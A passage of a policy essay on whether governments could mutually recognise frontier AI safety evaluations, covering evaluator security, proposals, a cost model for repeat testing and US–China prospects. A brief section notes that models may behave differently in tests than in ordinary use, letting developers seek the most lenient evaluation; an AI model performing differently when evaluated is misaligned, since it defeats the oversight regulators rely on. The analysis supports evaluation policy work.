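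Neutral assignment and a pooled fund address the financial side of this. An independent manager could run the fund, which would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. The developer would still control access, however. Letting several evaluators examine the same question and publish their disagreements would help, because a company would then have to win over all of them.

### Foreign evaluators and security

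An evaluator with access to unreleased models is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up its credits. In May others probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

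Evaluators reduce this danger by working on the developer's premises. METR's team at Anthropic uses company equipment, so the most sensitive material doesn't have to pass through METR's own systems. Accreditation could also include security checks, as the pooled fund's criteria would.

These measures protect against theft, but a government may also object to who the evaluators are. Although Apollo started in London, OpenAI has given it access to unreleased models. The US government could prevent such access by extending to evaluators the kind of ban on foreign nationals that it reportedly imposed on Anthropic's releases. That would exclude even a well-qualified British team.

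## What could a recognition arrangement for frontier evaluations cover?

If American rules denied British evaluators access to an American model, Britain could still ask what the American evaluators had found. The answer's usefulness would depend on how much Britain was willing to accept without checking for itself. A government can accept four things from abroad: the raw evidence from a test, an evaluator's competence, a finding about what a model can do, and the judgement that the model is safe enough to release.

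### From raw evidence to a release decision

Suppose an American evaluator tests whether a new model can break into a hospital's computer network. The evaluator builds 50 simulated networks, and the model gets into 12 of them.

If Japan accepts only the evidence, it receives the records of all 50 attempts, including the prompts, tools and settings, and draws its own conclusions. Japanese officials have to trust that the records are genuine and complete, but they don't have to agree with the Americans about what the records mean.

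Accepting the evaluator's competence is a bigger commitment because it covers future tests. Japan would put the evaluator on a list and stop checking its methods each time. It would have to trust the evaluator's skill and independence, and share the American view of what independence requires.

If Japan accepts the finding, its officials no longer study the records and just note that the model can break into some hospital networks. They rely on the evaluator having done this particular test well, and on the evaluator's choices, which partly reflect values. For example, an evaluator who worries about teenage hackers will give the model a small computing budget, while one who worries about foreign armies will give it a large one.

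If Japan accepted the release judgement, it would let the model onto its market because the United States had done so. Whether 12 break-ins out of 50 is tolerable depends on how well a country's hospitals defend themselves and how much it wants the model's benefits, so two governments can agree on every fact about the model and still decide differently.

The order is not strict, since a government could accept one finding after reading all the records and still distrust the evaluator's next report. Accepting a finding of danger also takes less trust than accepting a finding of safety, because a foreign expert can check the record of a successful break-in. A recognition arrangement could therefore start with findings of danger, which are also what other governments most need to know about.

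Recognition of release judgements is furthest off, partly because few governments have stated their limits. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that jurisdictions increasingly name the same kinds of test but don't converge on thresholds. Tests of how much a model adds to what a user could already do appear only twice in the sample, in the EU's Code of Practice and the British institute's 2024 approach to evaluations.

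### What the published proposals would cover

The most detailed plan for two particular bodies is *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on the EU AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. It suggests that the two recognise each other's evaluation results, find consistent ways to accredit evaluation developers, and agree on who tests which systems. The British institute might lead on new testing methods while the AI Office works on fitting them into regulation. Where methods are uncertain, however, the brief recommends that both bodies interpret the same results separately, to learn from any differences.

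Thurnherr and colleagues would leave release judgements to each side. Britain may want different thresholds from the EU for local risks, and they describe such priorities as political decisions, not scientific assessments. Their proposal is weakest where recognition would be most useful. They recommend close collaboration on work that isn't sensitive, but they also say the British institute's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers could be particularly important to the AI Office, and those tests are among the hardest to share.

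Howell and Ifayemi use "institutional interoperability" to mean that institutions have similar enough functions to cooperate or recognise each other's work. They suggest mutual recognition of evaluations as a possible later step, once governments have given their institutes enough resources and the science has improved. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a World Internet Conference report led by people from two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge, similarly recommends that governments first exchange methods and test jointly, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results".

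Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, makes a more modest proposal. Regulators would agree on what an evaluation report must contain, such as the model's version, the evaluator's access, the elicitation methods, the statistics and the known limitations, but no government would have to accept anyone else's conclusion. A regulator in Tokyo could decide whether a report written for the AI Office met Japan's own threshold. The institutes' network has since asked evaluators to record many of the same details, though only for automated tests. Christoph would add light accreditation that a new evaluator could complete within six months. He concedes that countries hoping to build their own AI industries may prefer domestic schemes even if these cost more.

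Other proposals concentrate on certificates and labels. *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI, proposes a standard label that reports a system's bias, energy use and data sources. A foreign buyer could use the label as evidence, but it doesn't cover dangerous capabilities. Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* recommends mutual recognition agreements for AI certification, which would need a standard to certify against. The government roadmap in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) puts verification systems two to four years after the start and cross-border integration at three to five years, by which time developers will have replaced their present models several times.

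Singapore is moving ahead with a domestic scheme to certify the competence of private AI testing firms, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, this is closer to accreditation than certification. Other governments could choose to rely on it.

Shared standards would make any of these arrangements easier to run. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) argues that AI institutes should help write them because they combine technical skill with government backing. Fort compares three groups of countries. The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly rich democracies, could work quickly and might agree on safety thresholds, but China and others could reject the result as illegitimate. A group that included both the United States and China could write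 plans for responding to incidents. The ISO/IEC committee on AI, with 39 participating members, has the broadest support but less technical expertise, and it usually revises a standard only every five years.

Fort's proposal is about standards rather than recognition, but a shared method would make foreign evidence and findings easier to use, and a shared threshold would make release judgements more similar. The institutes' guidance so far covers only methods.

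*International Governance of Civilian AI* makes the broadest proposal, an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting international oversight standards. States could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. Certification would cover the competence of a country's entire regulatory system, somewhat as the FDA assessed each European medicines authority. The threat of an import ban would give countries a strong reason to take part, but would also make refusing certification to a major power very hard.

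| Proposal | What governments would accept from abroad | What each would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Thurnherr and colleagues | Evidence, accredited evaluation developers and less sensitive findings | Risk thresholds and release |
| Howell and Ifayemi | Consistent documentation now, findings later | Release |
| *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* | Comparable evidence first, findings later | Release |
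| Christoph | Evidence in a common format and accredited evaluators | What the evidence means, and release |
| Fort | Shared methods and perhaps thresholds | Whether to adopt the standards |
| *International Governance of Civilian AI* | The competence of certified countries' oversight | Whether to impose import bans |

Political interest in testing has grown. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic statement from November, adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Mandatory tests would help recognition because foreign results could then replace a required domestic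 test.

### One model in three countries

Suppose Britain, Japan and Canada each require a hacking test before release, and a developer wants to sell one model in all three. Assume that a full test takes four weeks and costs $1 million, while reviewing another country's records and repeating a few runs takes one week and costs $200,000. Each full test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability that the model has, independently of the other tests. All these figures are invented.

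| | Full duplication | Shared evidence | Full recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done | Three tests | One test in Britain, reviews in Japan and Canada | One test in Britain |
| Cost | $3 million | $1.4 million | $1 million |
| Time | 4 weeks side by side, 12 in a queue | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Chance that nobody finds the capability | 0.8% | At most 20% | 20% |
| Who decides on release | Each country | Each country | Britain |

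Under full duplication, the developer has to arrange access three times and explain its model to three teams. The benefit is three chances to find the danger, and the chance that all three tests miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

That figure holds only if the three countries tell each other what they find. If they don't, each relies on its own test, and there is a 49% chance that at least one of them misses the capability and releases the model. Duplicating the tests without sharing the results therefore costs the most and leaves much of the benefit unused.

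With shared evidence, Britain runs the test and sends the full records to Japan and Canada. Reviewers there could notice that the software misread some answers or that a missing file spoiled several attempts. They would have more trouble noticing an attack that the British team never thought to try. In this example, sharing evidence saves $1.6 million, compared with $2 million for full recognition, provided the reviews are cheap.

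Full recognition saves the most money but leaves all three countries exposed to the same mistake. It also prevents Canada from applying its own limit. Suppose the model breaks into 12 of 50 networks, and Britain tolerates up to 15 while Canada tolerates only 10. Canada would block the model after running its own test or reading the British records, but under full recognition it must admit the model. Over time, Japan and Canada might also lose the people who could tell a good test from a bad one.

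If the countries recognised the British finding but not the British judgement, they would save just as much money and Canada could still block the model, but they would still share the same blind spot.

### When is a second test worth its cost?

A second test of the same model is worth its cost when:

p(m₁ − m₁₂)L > c

Here p is the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, and c is the cost of the second test. If the model has the capability, m₁ is the chance that the first test misses it, m₁₂ is the chance that both tests miss it, and m₁ − m₁₂ is the chance that only the second test catches it. L is the loss that detection avoids.

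Suppose p is 0.05 and two independent tests each miss 20% of dangerous capabilities. Both then miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The left side becomes 0.05 × (0.20 − 0.04) × L, or 0.008L, so the second test pays when L is more than 125 times c. If the test costs $1 million, the loss at stake must exceed $125 million. If the second team waits for the first result and tests only models that passed, the multiple falls to 120 because this saves the cost of retesting models that failed.

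The answer depends heavily on whether the tests are independent. If the teams use similar methods and both miss the capability together 15% of the time, the multiple rises from 125 to 400. If they always miss the same things, m₁₂ equals m₁ and the second test adds nothing. About 80 evaluations missed the flaw in Infineon's security chips, which suggests that well-qualified laboratories can miss the same things.

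Recognition is harder when evaluators disagree, but their differences can also make a second test useful. A government that wants the most from its money should therefore ask the second team to use different tools or a different theory of how an attacker would proceed. Common methods make results easier to compare, but they probably also make shared blind spots more likely.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If the second test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, it will raise false alarms for about 4.75% of all models but catch additional dangerous ones in only 0.8% of cases. That is about six false alarms for each additional catch, and each false alarm could delay a useful product. Nobody knows the real miss rates for frontier evaluations, so governments can use the formula to see which assumptions matter but not to calculate a reliable answer.

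The cost c should include the value of the other tests the second team could have run, because skilled evaluators are scarce. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that institutes might specialise, with one studying models' internal workings, for example, and another studying biological risks. If Britain has already tested a model for hacking, a Japanese test for biological risks may be more useful than a second test for hacking. But specialisation only works if Japan trusts the British result, and each country may lose the ability to check the other's speciality.

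### Choosing the most lenient evaluator

If approval in any of the three countries counts in all of them, the developer will probably apply where it expects the easiest test. Howell and Ifayemi expect consistent rules to reduce this shopping around, and Thurnherr and colleagues warn that fragmented rules encourage it. But governments could recognise each other's results before making their rules consistent, which would give developers more reason to shop around. *The Evaluation Differential* adds that a developer may know how its model behaves in ordinary use while regulators see only how it behaves in tests. Such a developer could look for the test its model handles best.

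The best-supported safeguard is Gujarat's combination of assigned auditors, central payment and repeat checks, but a single regulator supervised all the audited plants. An AI version would need several governments to share a fund and accept an evaluator that none of them had picked. The Common Criteria arrangement has neither feature. Its shadow certifications and limits on assurance level operate across borders, but they are better at catching incompetence than at preventing a certifier from being lenient when unobserved.

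### Secret tests and national security

A test for biological or cyber dangers can itself be dangerous if the wrong people obtain it, and Thurnherr and colleagues point out that each additional recipient is another possible target for thieves. The evaluator may also have no right to share the test. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article from the American think tank CFR, notes that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

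Governments could require developers to agree in advance that evaluators may send their reports to named foreign authorities. The transatlantic agreement on medicines similarly lets authorities share their factory inspection reports, which shows that officials can exchange commercial secrets in confidence. It is weaker support for exchanging the tests themselves, because a leaked factory report harms a company, while a leaked test might help someone build a weapon.

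A foreign expert could visit and watch the test without taking a copy home. Common Criteria members already judge certifiers this way, so recognition is possible even if the tests stay secret. However, outsiders then can't check whether different laboratories' results agree.

National security is harder to accommodate. Arrangements usually protect it with an exception, such as the one in the Common Criteria for products that protect classified information. Governments have accepted that exception for years because the arrangement still covers many ordinary products. An equivalent exception for AI could exclude the tests for hacking and biological weapons, which are the main reason to want an arrangement.

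Governments don't want to depend on secret American assessments or on developers' own claims, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. For Claude Mythos, they could read the British institute's own evaluation, in which the institute warned that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

Britain's access to unreleased models is still not secure. The US government's policy reversal in October, reported in The Straits Times, allows developers to share these models but doesn't require them to, and another change of policy could end that permission. A written agreement could at least require notice and consultation before such a change. The 1998 transatlantic agreement contained similar procedures, but they didn't prevent the collapse of its annex on electrical safety.

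### Countries without an institute

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions that have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies, so most governments have no evaluation results to offer in exchange. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assessed 24 countries, more than half of them rich, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for recognising certification, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders. The share is probably lower in the rest of the world, because the sample favoured countries with enough public information to assess.

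A recognition arrangement limited to a small group of institutes could leave other countries with models that the group had approved by its own standards. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) lists further obstacles for developing countries, including weak market incentives, limited representation in international forums and worries about diplomatic backlash.

The Common Criteria arrangement has an effective safeguard for countries that issue no certificates, which can join as consumers. A similar status would give a government without an institute access to evaluation reports that it could never afford to produce. But these reports would be of limited use if they didn't address the government's main concerns. Kenya, for example, might care most about how a model's safeguards hold up in Swahili, while a British evaluator tests in English. Partnership on AI advises developing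 countries to start from their own national risk assessments when choosing what to check. Consumer members of an AI arrangement would need some say over which languages and dangers the institutes test. This is practicable, since the institutes' joint exercises have already covered ten languages, although they included only one African country.

### The United States and China

Judgements about whether to release a model are the least promising candidates for mutual recognition by the United States and China. Carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, observes that both governments now want models assessed before release, but China wants this largely to control information, while the United States wants it for national security, cybersecurity and safety.

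Rivalry also makes it hard to share evidence honestly. A detailed report on what a model can't do shows competitors where the model is behind, and a report on what it can do may be taken as an advertisement or a threat. Each government would suspect the other of testing its own companies' models leniently.

Rivals have still exchanged some safety information. CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, which is about military AI, cites the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, when opposing states agreed on procedures to avoid escalation. Those measures are a precedent for warnings and notifications, such as the incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026, but not for relying on a rival's inspectors in place of one's own. The 1998 agreement is not an encouraging precedent either, since it joined close allies and still failed in several sectors.

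The United States and China could begin with models that anyone can download. Evaluators from both countries could run an agreed test on the same model and compare their records without needing access to a company's secrets. If the results differed, each side could rerun the other's test and look for the reason.
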